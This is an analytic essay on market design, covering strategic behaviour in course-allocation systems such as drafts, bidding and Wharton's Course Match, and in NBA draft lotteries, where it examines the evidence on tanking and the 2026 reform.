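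Every fourth-year student got their first choice in all four months, and 89 per cent of third-years did in at least three. These figures are limited evidence for the draft, because fourth-years had the whole catalogue to themselves and the study measures success by submitted lists, which some students had misranked. It also gives no matching figures for the old system. A simulation offers a better comparison. Among 100 simulated students with random tastes, each choosing among five courses a month, 98 per cent got at least three of their four first choices under the draft, compared with 81 per cent under a random serial dictatorship.

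The new draft did not stop strategic ranking. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had missed a course they wanted because they ranked it too low. Others had ranked popular courses above ones they preferred, taking seats from students who wanted them more.

Hoshino and Raible-Clark had proposed a proxy program to prevent this. At each turn, it would find the student's favourite available course in each month still open and pick the one with the fewest seats left. If the student later missed a course they preferred to one the program had already picked, it would go back and choose differently.

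Focus groups of students and teachers rejected the proxy because they found it too complicated and thought it would unfairly help students whose main subject was in low demand. A physics student, for example, could count on getting physics courses late and use the early turns for popular psychology electives. But a physics student who understands the ordinary draft can already do this by hand. The proxy would have given every physics student an advantage that only those who noticed it had before, and psychology students would have been worse off.

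At Quest, taking one course ruled out all the others that month, so the best schedule could depend on how much a student valued each course. The proposed proxy treated a student's first choice as worth more than all lower choices combined. It would therefore have chosen a student's 1st, 18th, 19th and 20th choices over their 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th, and Hoshino and Raible-Clark concede that most students would not do the same.

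### Bidding with points

A ranked list doesn't show how strongly each student wants a course, so some schools try to find out by having students bid. Kellogg and Harvard's public policy school, the Kennedy School, have both used bidding.

*Harvard Kennedy School Students Split Over Bidding-Based Course Registration Process* (Mao and Patel) describes the school's bidding rules. Graduating students receive 1,000 points for the year, and nearly all first-years in the main policy degree receive 300. The highest bidders for a course get in, and the school refunds whatever they bid above the lowest successful bid. Unsuccessful bidders get all their points back. Students may carry points into the next term but not into the next academic year. Only about a tenth of the school's courses are oversubscribed, so most need no bidding.

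A spokesperson told the two reporters that bidding lets students show how strongly they feel about a course. The law school of the University of Colorado at Boulder gave students a similar explanation in its guidelines: by dividing 100 points among courses, "you express the strength of your preferences" (quoted in Sonmez and Unver 2010). Sonmez and Unver argue that schools are wrong to read bids this way. A bid has to both state a preference and offer a price, and a sensible student will bid with the likely price in mind.

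For example, suppose a student prefers History to Venture Capital but has room for only one of them. The student bids on both in case one bid fails, putting 60 on Venture Capital and 40 on History because Venture Capital will probably require a higher bid. Both bids are high enough to get a place. A school that treats the higher bid as the student's preference will assign Venture Capital, even though the student preferred History. The school could avoid this mistake by asking for a ranking as well as bids.

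That would not remove the need to predict prices. A student whose favourite course usually has empty seats should bid almost nothing for it and save the points for popular courses, much as a Harvard Business School student should move such a course down the list. The student loses the course if it fills this time. Harvard Kennedy School's refunds reduce the points lost by bidding too much on a course, but students still have to divide a limited number of points before they know the prices. One student told Mao and Patel that they had bid about 400 points on a course in the autumn and then nearly run out for the spring.

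Points also differ from money because they are worthless once the year ends. A low bid in an ordinary auction suggests that the bidder would rather spend the money elsewhere. But a student with leftover points in the final term may as well spend them all, even on a course they only mildly want. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) cites Sönmez and Ünver's work, and field and laboratory studies by Krishna and Ünver, in concluding that auctions with artificial money can produce inefficient and unfair results.

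### Prices without bids

In 2011 Budish proposed a rule, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, that keeps artificial money but eliminates bidding by students. Students report their preferences, and a computer randomly assigns them nearly equal budgets. It then looks for course prices at which demand for each course matches the number of seats when every student gets the best schedule they can afford. Because the computer buys courses only after finding the prices, it never bids too much or too little.

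A small example shows why the budgets cannot be exactly equal. Ana and Ben each take two of four courses, and each course has one seat. Both value Venture Capital at 10, Negotiation at 7, History at 6 and Tax at 2, and value a pair at the sum of the two. If both have 100 tokens, they can afford the same pairs and will choose the same one at any prices, so the computer can never divide the courses between them.

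Now suppose Ana has 101 tokens and Ben has 100, and the computer sets these prices:

| Course | Price | Value to each student |
|---|---|---|
| Venture Capital | 60 | 10 |
| Negotiation | 51 | 7 |
| History | 50 | 6 |
| Tax | 0 | 2 |

Ana cannot afford Venture Capital with either Negotiation or History. Her best affordable pair is Negotiation and History, which costs 101 tokens and is worth 13 to her. Ben is one token short of that pair, so he takes Venture Capital and Tax, which are worth 12 to him. Every seat has one taker. Ben envies Ana, but he would not if she lost either of her courses. Budish showed that when budgets are close enough, taking one course away from the envied student would end any envy under this rule.

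A ranking list would not be enough for this rule, because it would not show the computer which pair Ana prefers.

Even with unequal budgets, there may be no prices at which demand exactly matches the available seats, which is why the name includes "approximate". Budish proved that if a school offers M courses and no student takes more than k, some set of prices keeps the sum of the squared errors, measured in seats, to kM/2 or less. With 300 courses and a limit of eight per student, this bound is 1,200, which would allow an error of two seats in every course. The bound does not grow with the number of students, so it matters less in a school with larger classes.

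### Strategy-proofness in the large

A student's report could still shift the prices slightly, so the rule isn't fully strategy-proof. But it meets a weaker standard that Azevedo and Budish call "strategy-proof in the large", which means the possible gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the class grows.

The price-based rule meets this standard because no student envies anyone with a smaller budget. The student with the larger budget could have bought the same courses. In a large class, a student who copies another student's report faces roughly the same prices with the same random budget, so they can expect roughly what students who honestly submit that report receive. If those students get nothing better with the same or a smaller budget, copying them brings no real gain.

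The Harvard draft fails this test, as the four-course example showed. When everyone submits an honest list, the luckiest student in group B envies even the unluckiest student in group A, who gets courses 1 and 2. The group B student can get those courses by copying group A's list. Under the price-based rule, the computer would already have bought courses 1 and 2 for the group B student if that student could afford them.

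### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, introduced a version of this rule called Course Match in autumn 2013, replacing an auction. The school had about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Budish, in the 2015 talk *Can “Complex” Market Designs Make it from Theory to Practice?*, acknowledges that one might doubt whether a school could use such a rule, because in theory students rank every possible schedule and a computer solves a very hard problem to find the prices.

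Wharton asked students to rate each course from 0 to 100. They could also add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair of courses, for example to show that they wanted either Entrepreneurship or Venture Capital but not both. The program showed students the schedules their ratings ranked highest, so they could correct the ratings if the order looked wrong. Second-year students had a base budget of 5,000 tokens plus a random supplement of at most about 80. First-years had smaller budgets.

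Wharton could not exceed its classrooms' capacity, so Budish and colleagues added two stages to the original rule. The computer first searched for prices at which demand roughly matched the number of seats. It then raised the prices of overfull courses until every class fitted. This left some seats empty in courses that students wanted, so the computer gave each student 10 per cent more to spend on those seats. Second-years went first, and within each year, students with the smallest random budget supplements had priority.

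Seven powerful servers spent 48 hours on the search for spring 2014, solving about 4.5 billion small optimization problems. In the result Wharton used, the prices of the empty seats added up to only 0.07 per cent of the total for all seats.

Budish and colleagues compared the first year of Course Match with the last year of the auction. The survey figures are the share of students who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale.

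| Measure | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Second-years with three or more of them, autumn | 5% | 0% |
| Rated the registration system effective | 24% | 53% |
| Were satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Thought the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |

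Some of the improvement in fairness follows directly from the design of Course Match, which limits the total price of a student's schedule to their budget plus 10 per cent, so few students could afford several of the most expensive courses. A student with none of those courses may also be happy, having wanted cheaper ones. Budish and colleagues could not measure envy under the auction, because students' bids did not reflect their true preferences.

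The survey evidence is more direct, but it compares different years without a control group. The auction's effectiveness rating had already fallen from 43 per cent in 2010 and 2011 to 24 per cent in its last year, so part of the rise under Course Match may reflect an unusually bad final year for the auction. Course Match still scored higher than the auction's earlier 43 per cent. The fairness score rose so much that chance or a change in the student body is unlikely to explain all of it.

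Budish and Judd Kessler ran the experiment that persuaded Wharton to adopt the rule. In it, the rule produced fairer and more efficient allocations than the auction, even though students made mistakes in reporting their preferences. Strategy-proofness in the large removes the need to guess what other students will do, but it doesn't correct for mistakes students make in rating courses.

### Testing whether students could game the prices

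Budish and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the formal guarantee for large classes applies only when students greatly outnumber the different reports they could submit. No school comes close, because there are so many ways to rank whole schedules. Budish and colleagues therefore tested students' incentives directly, which required a much faster way to find prices.

The new method raises the price of every overfull course at once and lowers the prices of courses with unsold seats. At each step, it also searches for tiny changes to students' budgets that would remove the remaining errors. It solved the largest problems tested in under an hour on an ordinary laptop and matched demand exactly in every case. A school using it does not need Wharton's two extra stages.

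The budget changes created a new opportunity for gaming. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which she prefers to computing and which has unlimited places. The program may lower her budget slightly so that Bob gets the computing seat. Its safeguard would prevent this if Alice started with the larger budget and would envy Bob, but she doesn't envy him because she prefers research alone to computing alone.

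If Alice pretends to like research less than computing, the program will treat her as envying Bob and protect her budget. She still keeps her research place because it is free. This is close to the simple manipulation of the Harvard draft, in which a student lowers the ranking of a course that never fills. Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for over a year before their program for detecting manipulations found this one, which they had not foreseen.

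Changing the definition of envy fixed the problem. The program now checks whether Alice would prefer Bob's courses together with any free courses she likes. She would, because she prefers computing and research together to research alone, so the program protects her budget without her having to lie.

The final version was very hard to manipulate in data from three business schools. The table shows how many students the program found a profitable misreport for. Where the program was given every classmate's preferences, the average gain is in brackets.

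| School | Harvard draft, classmates' preferences known | Harvard draft, only general tastes known | Final price-based rule, classmates' preferences known | Final price-based rule, only general tastes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school, about 150 students | 66 (8.0%) | 63 | 1 (0.04%) | 0 |
| Ivy League school, about 500 students | 107 (23.5%) | 117 | 1 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Another school, about 500 students | 87 (26.3%) | 64 | 0 | 0 |

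The second column supports the argument that students can game the Harvard draft without knowing what particular classmates want. In two of the three schools, the program found about as many opportunities to do so, or more, when it was given only the general pattern of tastes.

The results for the price-based rule are encouraging but not conclusive. The program tried only simple changes to the ratings of individual courses, and a student might think of a cleverer strategy. It also used as few as five simulated runs to search for each manipulation, so it could have missed small gains, although it used many more runs to check the manipulations it found. An earlier version of the rule, without the new definition of envy, looked safe at two of the schools but turned out to be open to gaming at the Ivy League school, so a future data set could reveal another weakness.

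### What students have to report

Wharton had used Course Match for six semesters when Budish and colleagues published their account in 2017. By 2023, a version of the faster algorithm was in use through Schedule Scout, the commercial product of Cognomos, the company with ties to two of the researchers. The 2017 paper disclosed that some of its authors might benefit if Course Match was sold, so independent evaluations would be useful.

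Price-based allocation requires more work from students than a draft does. A student who rates twenty courses has 190 pairs to consider adjusting, though most will need no adjustment. Wharton decided against letting students adjust groups of three or more courses because it thought the extra complexity outweighed the benefit. Some schools ask students only to label courses favourite, great, good or fair, and a formula turns the labels into numbers. This makes reporting easier, but a student whose real preferences do not fit the formula may get the wrong schedule.

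The work a draft requires is harder to see because students do it themselves, by studying demand figures, taking part in trial runs and guessing what their classmates will do. I think the price-based rule is probably worth the additional effort for a school with a few very popular courses, where these guesses matter most, but a school where most courses have room would gain much less.

Bissias and colleagues object that Course Match requires highly complex reports from students. They tested a simpler alternative, Yankee Swap, on simulated students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Students report only which courses they want and which combinations are possible. They take turns choosing, but a student may take a seat from a classmate who can replace it with another course that the classmate wants. With suitable yes-or-no preferences, no student can gain by lying or would prefer a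 classmate's schedule by more than one course, and as many seats as possible go to students who want them.

Yankee Swap is consistent with the impossibility theorems because they apply to students who rank every course, while it treats all the courses a student wants as equally good. That may suit an undergraduate who needs any four courses that count towards a degree, but it would be a poor fit for HBS, where students care a great deal about which ten courses they get.

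## Losing games to choose earlier: the evidence

The proxy draft and the price-based rule both deal with false rankings. Neither would stop an NBA team from tanking, which changes the picking order and can help the team even when every team chooses sincerely. Suppose a team moves from sixth to fifth in a one-round draft by swapping places with the team ahead of it. The first four teams take the same players as before, so the team can take either the player it would have got at sixth or the one its rival would have taken. An earlier turn therefore never hurts it.

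### What one more loss is worth

An extra loss helps a team only if it moves the team down the standings, and under a lottery that only improves its odds. The expected gain is the increase in the team's chance of a better pick, multiplied by how much more that pick is worth than the one it would otherwise get. The team has to weigh this gain against lost ticket sales, any lost playoff income, fines and damage to its reputation.

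The first part of the calculation is how much a team raised its chance of the first pick by finishing one place lower. The table shows this increase in percentage points, using the odds in theScore's *NBA board approves lottery reform for 2019 draft*.

| Change in the standings | Odds before 2019 | Odds from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-worst to worst | 5.1 | 0 |
| Fourth-worst to third-worst | 3.7 | 1.5 |
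| Sixth-worst to fifth-worst | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Eighth-worst to seventh-worst | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tenth-worst to ninth-worst | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Under the 2019 odds, finishing last no longer gives a team a better chance at the first pick than finishing second-last. The change also gave teams in the middle of the lottery a stronger incentive to lose.

The second part is the difference in value between picks, which tends to be largest at the top of the draft. *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing and colleagues, 2010) estimated that first picks produced 45 wins over their first five seasons and that a third of them became superstars. It also found that a team's gate revenue rose by about $4.5 million in the season after it picked first, and by half as much after it picked second.

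By their estimate, a team would have to lose more than twenty extra games before lower ticket sales cancelled out the $4.5 million. That comparison makes tanking look more profitable than it was, because under the weighted lottery even the worst record brought only a 25 per cent chance of the first pick. Finishing worst rather than second-worst added at most about $230,000 in expected gate revenue, roughly what one extra loss cost, so one season's ticket sales can hardly explain why a team would tank.

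A star's longer-term value explains it better. The league has fixed the pay of first-round picks since 1995, so a team that drafts a star gets him for several years at well below his market price. In *The Amateur Draft, Competitive Balance, and Tanking in the National Basketball Association*, Soebbing (2011) cites a median surplus of $2.7 million a season for starters still on restricted contracts. He adds that salary rules make it hard for a bad team to get a star by trade.

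Philadelphia took this reasoning furthest. It won 19, 18 and 10 games in three successive seasons in the mid-2010s and had a top-three pick four years running (The Ringer, 2025). *Should more teams “trust the process” of tanking?* compares the team with a statistical stand-in built from other teams and concludes that tanking raised both its wins and its operating income. The result covers only one team, which used one of its picks on Joel Embiid, a future Most Valuable Player.

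A single place in the standings can also matter much more when a team has traded away a future pick. Teams often protect such picks, which means they keep the pick if it lands high enough in the draft. Near that cutoff, one more loss may decide whether the team has a first-round pick at all. *What NBA players, coaches and execs are saying about tanking* (Slater, 2026) reports that a Golden State executive later admitted the team had tanked in 2011–12 to keep a pick with top-seven protection.

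### Who does the losing

Players have little reason to lose on purpose, because they are competing for their next contract and a high draft pick may take their job. Soebbing therefore expects to find tanking in the decisions of coaches and executives. Slater's interviews support this. Buddy Hield, for example, said that Indiana cut his minutes late in the 2022–23 season, just before he was due to negotiate an extension, and that the reduction cost him money.

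Management can lose games without asking anyone to play badly. In the last week of the 2021–22 season, Oklahoma City signed three players whom the league considered below NBA standard and gave them about 40 minutes a night in the final four games. Opponents outscored the team by 85 to 95 points during each player's time on the court. Oklahoma City finished with 24 wins, one fewer than Indiana, and so had the fourth-worst record instead of the fifth-worst.

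That one-win difference gave Oklahoma City a 12.5 percent chance of the first pick instead of 10.5 percent. The lottery then moved Oklahoma City up to second and Indiana down to sixth. Oklahoma City took Chet Holmgren, who started for its championship team three years later. The move to second was mostly luck, but the team had improved its odds, even though the three players may have been trying as hard as they could.

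### Changes to the rules as experiments

Under the coin toss, only the last-placed team in each conference could pick first or second. In 1984 some owners and officials complained that teams were losing deliberately. Soebbing reports that Pat Williams, a former Philadelphia general manager, later spoke of Houston's "complete swan dive". Houston picked first in 1984 and took Hakeem Olajuwon.

The league responded with a lottery that gave every team outside the playoffs the same chance. Golden State had the worst record in the lottery's first season and got the seventh pick. Owners then complained that the draft was no longer helping the weakest teams. From 1987 the lottery decided only the first three picks, so the worst team could fall no lower than fourth, and from 1990 the odds favoured the worst records. Orlando won in 1993 with one chance in 66, after also picking first in 1992, and the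 league shifted the odds much further towards the worst teams. Those odds lasted until the 2019 draft, when the three worst teams received equal odds and the worst could fall to fifth, according to Hoops Rumors (2017).

| First draft under the rule | Rule for the first pick | Points gained by finishing last instead of second-last |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Coin toss between the last teams in each conference | 50, within a conference |
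| 1985 | Equal odds for all teams outside the playoffs | 0 |
| 1990 | 16.7 per cent for the worst team | 1.5 |
| 1994 | 25 per cent for the worst team | About 5 |
| 2019 | 14 per cent for each of the three worst teams | 0 |

Economists have used these rule changes as rough experiments. Teams eliminated from playoff contention may lose more because their players are injured or demoralized, or because they are trying out young players. Those reasons apply under any draft rule. If the draft is responsible for the extra losses, they should shrink when the reward for losing disappears.

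### What happened to eliminated teams

In *Losing to win*, Taylor and Trogdon (2002) compared every regular-season game from the last season of the coin toss, the first season of the equal lottery and the first season of the weighted lottery. Their model predicted each result from the venue, the two teams' records up to that day, and whether either team had already secured a playoff place or been eliminated. It therefore accounted for bad teams losing anyway and for the strength of their remaining opponents.

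Taylor and Trogdon found that in 1983–84, teams eliminated from the playoffs were 22 per cent less likely to win than the rest of the model predicted. They found no such effect in 1984–85, when losing did not improve a team's draft odds. The effect returned in 1989–90, at 19 per cent. We would expect this pattern if teams were responding to the draft.

Soebbing ran the same model again and added 1993–94, the first season with the steeper odds. Each game appears twice in his data, once for each team, which makes 8,090 observations. His estimates imply these chances of winning a game that would otherwise be even:

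| Season | Draft rule | Games played by eliminated teams | Eliminated team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Coin toss | About 40 | 36% |
| 1984–85 | Equal lottery | About 45 | 44% |
| 1989–90 | Weighted lottery | About 115 | 30% |
| 1993–94 | Steeper weighted lottery | About 135 | 26% |

The 1984–85 figure isn't statistically distinguishable from 50 per cent, so Soebbing, like Taylor and Trogdon, concludes that the equal lottery ended tanking. But about 45 games are too few to show this. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in 1993–94, and the difference between 1983–84 and 1984–85 could easily be due to chance. The two later seasons are much stronger evidence that eliminated teams lost more than they should have.

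The sizes of the effects also match the incentives only loosely. Eliminated teams did worse in 1989–90, when finishing last added 1.5 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick, than in 1983–84, when it added 50. One reason may be that very few teams could finish last in their conference in 1983–84, while the weighted lottery in 1989–90 gave every team outside the playoffs something to gain from another loss.

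Price and colleagues analyzed all NBA games from 1977 to 2007, allowing for lasting differences between teams and between seasons. They found at most very weak evidence of tanking under the coin toss and none under the equal lottery. The coin-toss finding contradicts Taylor and Trogdon's result for 1983–84. Eliminated teams did tank under the weighted lotteries, and more persistently after the league fixed rookies' pay in 1995. That timing supports the economic explanation, since the pay scale made a high pick cheaper. But the league had made the lottery odds steeper only the year before, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

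Evidence from hockey gives less support to the theory that teams lose to get earlier picks. Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, found that eliminated teams in the National Hockey League lost more often and gave their better players less time on the ice. But changes in the league's draft rules had no systematic effect on how often these teams lost.

### Whether the losses are deliberate

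A team's full-season record is a poor measure of its strength in April. The team may have traded its best players in February, and others may be injured. The model would then predict too many wins, and the shortfall would look like tanking. The main reply to this objection is to compare results under different draft rules, though that comparison relies heavily on the few games from the 1980s.

Soebbing, Humphreys and Mason, in *Exploring Incentives to Lose in Professional Team Sports*, looked for another sign of strategic losing by comparing games within a team's conference with games outside it. Under the coin toss, a loss within the conference counted double because it moved the loser down and a direct rival up. A team that was merely weak or tired should do equally badly in both.

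In Soebbing's version of this test, eliminated teams were significantly less likely to win conference games in 1983–84, 1989–90 and 1993–94. In the last two of those seasons, the estimated effect was larger in non-conference games (37 against 17 per cent in 1989–90 and 32 against 24 per cent in 1993–94), but it fell just short of significance because there were fewer such games. For 1983–84, when the conference mattered most, he could not estimate the non-conference effect. His estimates therefore don't support his conclusion that teams preferred to tank within their conference.

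To see what bookmakers believed, he also compared the point spread, the margin the betting market expects, with the actual margin in 7,339 games from 2003–04 to 2008–09. In every season, bookmakers expected eliminated teams to do worse than other teams of the same strength, by 1.2 to 4.0 points at home and 1.0 to 3.7 points away. The estimates were similar when he let each team's strength change about every twenty games.

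Actual scores were much noisier, and only one of the twelve corresponding estimates was significant. Soebbing calls this little evidence of tanking, and points out that a tanking team doesn't need to lose heavily. For home teams, the scores fit the bookmakers' markdown better than he suggests. All six estimates go in the expected direction and average 2.8 points, compared with a markdown of 2.3. For away teams, the average is almost zero. Bookmakers who know that a star won't play will mark his team down whatever the reason for his absence.

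### Line-ups before and after the 2019 change

Economists have tested the effect of the 2019 odds by studying line-ups instead of results, which accounts for injuries more directly. They used more than half a million plays from each of the 2017–18 and 2018–19 seasons. For every team and game, they simulated up to 100,000 ways to divide the minutes among the players available that night. They measured how far the coach's actual choice fell short of the best one for the same level of risk.

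No team ever chose the best possible combination, as expected, since the researchers knew how the players would perform and the coaches did not. A shortfall that grew as a team approached the bottom of the standings would suggest deliberate losing. This happened in 2017–18, but only among the six worst teams and mainly in the second half of the season. The effect was stronger away from home, where a poor performance is less likely to put off paying fans. It disappeared in 2018–19, under the flatter odds.

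A weaker draft class can't explain the change, because the 2019 draft offered Zion Williamson and Ja Morant, and the researchers forecast that its top players would be better than those of 2018. But the worst teams' records were 10 to 20 per cent more spread out in 2018–19, so a single loss was less likely to change a team's place. The test compares only one season before with one after, so it can't rule out that this wider spread explains the change.

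The method also misses the simplest way to tank, which is to leave a healthy star out for the whole game. He then isn't counted among the available players, so the remaining line-up may look close to ideal. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* recommends that future research specify its measures in advance and test places in the standings where the lottery odds don't change. An apparent effect there would suggest a cause other than the draft.

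Evan Wasch, an NBA executive, told The Ringer (2026) that the reforms had improved teams' behaviour. In 2021 the league also formally adopted a play-in tournament, which keeps more teams in contention for longer. But by the time Wasch spoke, tanking was spreading again.

### The 2025–26 season

Slater counted at least eight teams trying to lose in 2025–26. The average margin of victory was 13.1 points, the largest in NBA history. By April, the last team in a play-in place led the next by at least ten games in both conferences, according to Bleacher Report. Commissioner Adam Silver said in February that teams were behaving worse than in recent memory (ASAP Sports, *Commissioner Adam Silver Press Conference*, 2026).

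The coming draft was unusually strong, which raised the value of a high pick. The flatter odds may also have led more teams to tank, since a middling team now gained more from each place it dropped. One executive told Slater that in earlier years only one or two teams tanked at a time. Injuries make it hard to say how many of the losses were deliberate. Indiana was without Tyrese Haliburton, its best player, and three of Sacramento's highest-paid players had season-ending surgery in February.

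Some teams may have planned to lose from the start of the season. Four teams had two wins or fewer after about thirteen games, which Front Office Sports attributed to rosters built to lose. Studies that test whether teams play worse after elimination would miss this kind of tanking, because it already affects a team's record before elimination.

On 12 February the league fined Utah $500,000 and Indiana $100,000. In two away games, Utah had taken out two of its best players, Lauri Markkanen and Jaren Jackson Jr., before the fourth quarter and not brought them back. It was leading both times. It lost to Orlando by three points and beat Miami by four, according to CBS Sports' *NBA fines Jazz $500,000 and Pacers $100,000 over roster management*. Utah's owner, Ryan Smith, objected that the league had fined his team over a game it won.

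The fine didn't depend on the result. In a statement reproduced by Sports Illustrated (2026), the league called Utah's conduct "detrimental to the league" because the players could have continued and the outcomes were still in doubt. Utah had a strong reason to avoid winning. It would lose its first-round pick to Oklahoma City unless the pick fell in the top eight, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tankers beware* (2026).

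Indiana broke the league's 2023 player participation policy by leaving three starters, Pascal Siakam, Andrew Nembhard and Aaron Nesmith, out of an entire game against Utah on 3 February. After a review that involved an independent physician, the league decided that they could have played, at least for reduced minutes, and that Indiana could have rested them in other games instead, according to Fieldhouse Files' *NBA fines Pacers, Jazz over roster decisions amid tanking concerns*. Indiana's coach, Rick Carlisle, disputed the medical judgment and said the league had asked whether the team considered medicating Nesmith so that he could play.

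The fines had little visible effect. Bobby Marks, an analyst and former team executive, claimed that one team would gladly pay any fine to secure a top pick, according to Awful Announcing. By 8 April the league had fined nobody else for benching players mid-game, although the practice had spread. Coaches could justify it by saying that a player had reached his minutes limit. In March, Utah signed Andersson Garcia, a little-known player from the NBA's development league, for ten days and played him for 169 minutes in five games. Opponents outscored Utah by 69 points during those minutes.

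Sacramento hurt its draft odds by winning. It kept playing its veterans, won seven of fifteen games and rose from the worst record to the fifth-worst. Its chance of the first pick fell from 14 to 10.5 per cent, and it was no longer certain of a top-five pick. But a bad record did not guarantee one of the first few picks. Indiana had one of the worst records in the league, but its pick, which went to the Clippers, was only fifth.

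Silver also doubted whether the standings still showed which teams needed help. He said it wasn't clear that the 30th team was much worse than the 22nd, given the incentive to lose. If he is right, the draft may be sending the best young players to the teams most willing to lose rather than to the weakest. He did not want league officials to keep judging each suspicious line-up, which he thought would damage relations with the teams. In May 2026 the league's owners approved a new lottery instead.

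## Draft lotteries designed to discourage losing

A league that gives its weakest teams the best picks also rewards teams that lose on purpose. It can remove that reward by giving every team the same chance at the best picks, but then the draft stops helping the teams that need it most. Since 1985, the NBA has moved back and forth between helping weak teams and discouraging losing. Its new lottery gives the three worst teams much less help so that no team gains by finishing among them.

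*Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives* (Banchio and Munro, 2021) proves that a league that looks only at the final standings cannot favour the worst teams without sometimes rewarding losing. Suppose the worst team gets a better chance at the top pick than the second-worst. In some seasons, a team already out of the playoffs could still finish in either place. Winning gains it nothing, while losing improves its chance at the pick, so it has an incentive to lose. If the league never favours a better non-playoff team over a worse one, the only rule that avoids this problem is an equal lottery among all non-playoff teams. Munro told Scientific American that "there will always be some tanking" if the NBA uses the draft to promote long-term balance.

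### How the 3-2-1 lottery works

The NBA's new rules, which apply to the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts, favour some better teams over the worst ones. Each team in the lottery gets one, two or three balls:

| Regular-season finish | Teams | Balls each | Chance of first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| The other seven teams that miss the play-in | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
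| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

The lottery has 37 balls, so each gives a team a 2.7 per cent chance of the first pick. The worst team had a 14 per cent chance under the previous odds.

The play-in tournament decides the last two playoff places in each conference. The teams in seventh and eighth play each other for one place, and the loser then plays the winner of a game between ninth and tenth for the other. The team that wins this last place keeps its lottery balls, two if it finished ninth or tenth and one if it finished seventh or eighth. Two of the sixteen lottery teams will therefore also be in the playoffs every year.

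The league will draw all sixteen picks, whereas the old lottery decided only the first four. According to Hoops Rumors, the three worst teams cannot fall below 12th; under the old rules, the worst team could fall no lower than fifth. No team may pick first two years in a row or in the top five three years in a row. These limits would have prevented Philadelphia's four successive top-three picks.

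The limit on top-five picks seems to apply to a pick even after a team trades it. Hoops Rumors cites a report that the league will count the 2025 and 2026 drafts toward the limit, and Utah picked fifth and second in those drafts. Utah's 2027 pick therefore can't land in the top five, even though Memphis now has a claim on it. The plan passed 29–1, with Memphis voting against it.

The league can also reduce a tanking team's lottery odds or move its pick. This should deter teams more than a fine does, because it takes away the draft advantage they were losing to get. But the league still has to decide whether a team lost on purpose, which Silver had wanted to avoid.

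### Who still gains by losing

The next table shows what a team gains or loses by dropping across each boundary. It also gives the average pick, calculated from the number of balls each team has. For example, a team with three balls is drawn before a team with two balls three times in five. The averages leave out the limits on repeat winners and the rule that keeps the three worst teams in the top twelve.

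| The team drops | Chance of first pick | Average pick |
|---|---|---|
| From winning to losing the game between seventh and eighth | 0 to 2.7% | 17th or later to 11.4 |
| From losing that game to finishing ninth | 2.7 to 5.4% | 11.4 to 8.9 |
| From tenth in its conference to missing the play-in | 5.4 to 8.1% | 8.9 to 7.3 |
| From tenth-worst in the league to fourth-worst | No change | No change |
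| From fourth-worst to third-worst | 8.1 to 5.4% | 7.3 to 8.9 |
| From third-worst to worst | No change | No change |

A team that has missed the play-in cannot gain a lottery ball by losing. Under the previous odds, falling from tenth-worst to fourth-worst raised a team's chance of the first pick from 3 to 12.5 per cent. Now the same fall leaves its number of balls unchanged, and it loses a ball if it falls one more place, to third-worst. A team in the bottom three late in the season therefore has a reason to win enough games to move out of it.

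The guarantee of a top-twelve pick weakens that reason to avoid the bottom three. The three worst teams, with two balls each, would otherwise each fall to 13th or lower about a quarter of the time. The guarantee brings their average pick to about eighth, less than one place behind the teams with three balls. A team that cares more about avoiding a very late pick than about getting a chance at the first might even prefer to finish in the bottom three.

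Drawing all the picks also affects traded picks. Under the new rules, a team with top-eight protection, like Utah in 2025–26, can't improve its odds of keeping its pick once it has three balls. The league has also banned protections in the 12th-to-15th range. Otherwise, a team could protect its pick down to 12th and guarantee keeping it by finishing in the bottom three.

The incentive to lose has moved up the standings, to teams that could still make the play-in. Suppose both teams have an even chance of winning each play-in game. The team in tenth has to win twice, so it has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the playoffs. If it drops to eleventh, it loses that chance but its odds of getting the first pick rise by 2.7 percentage points. A team that cared only about these two prizes would choose to drop if it valued the first pick more than about nine times as much as a playoff place. For a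 weaker team with a 10 per cent chance of reaching the playoffs, the threshold is only about four times. Dropping to eleventh also improves the odds of picking second, third or fourth, which makes it more attractive.

Dropping from eighth to ninth reduces a team's playoff chances more. The team in eighth needs to win only one of two games, so it has a 75 per cent chance of making the playoffs, compared with 25 per cent for the team in ninth. A team that drops to ninth therefore gives up 50 percentage points to raise its chance of the first pick by about four, from an average of 1.4 per cent to 5.4. Few teams are likely to make that trade unless the draft class is exceptional.

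Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, likewise thinks the biggest risk is that teams will choose to fall out of the play-in race. Defector made a similar criticism of the proposal before the vote. theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform* is more favourable, and predicts that the rules will discourage the most shameless tanking without ending it. That seems right, because a team trying to finish eleventh in its conference, unlike one trying to finish last, has to keep winning fairly often.

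### The opening weeks of 2026–27

Before the season, bookmakers' forecasts of each team's wins suggested a more even league (Bellus, 2026, *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*). By 11 November, about an eighth of the way through the season, Bennett thought the new lottery rules might be working, but that it was too early to tell whether any team would give up (2026, *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league*).

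These signs prove very little. The forecasts show only what bookmakers expected, and bookmakers may have had other reasons to expect closer teams. FanSided's *Ranking every 1-win NBA team by their chances of making the playoffs* (2026) shows that several teams still had only one win in early November, but a bad start doesn't show whether a team is trying. The incentive to miss the play-in will also be strongest in March and April, when teams know how close they are to tenth place.

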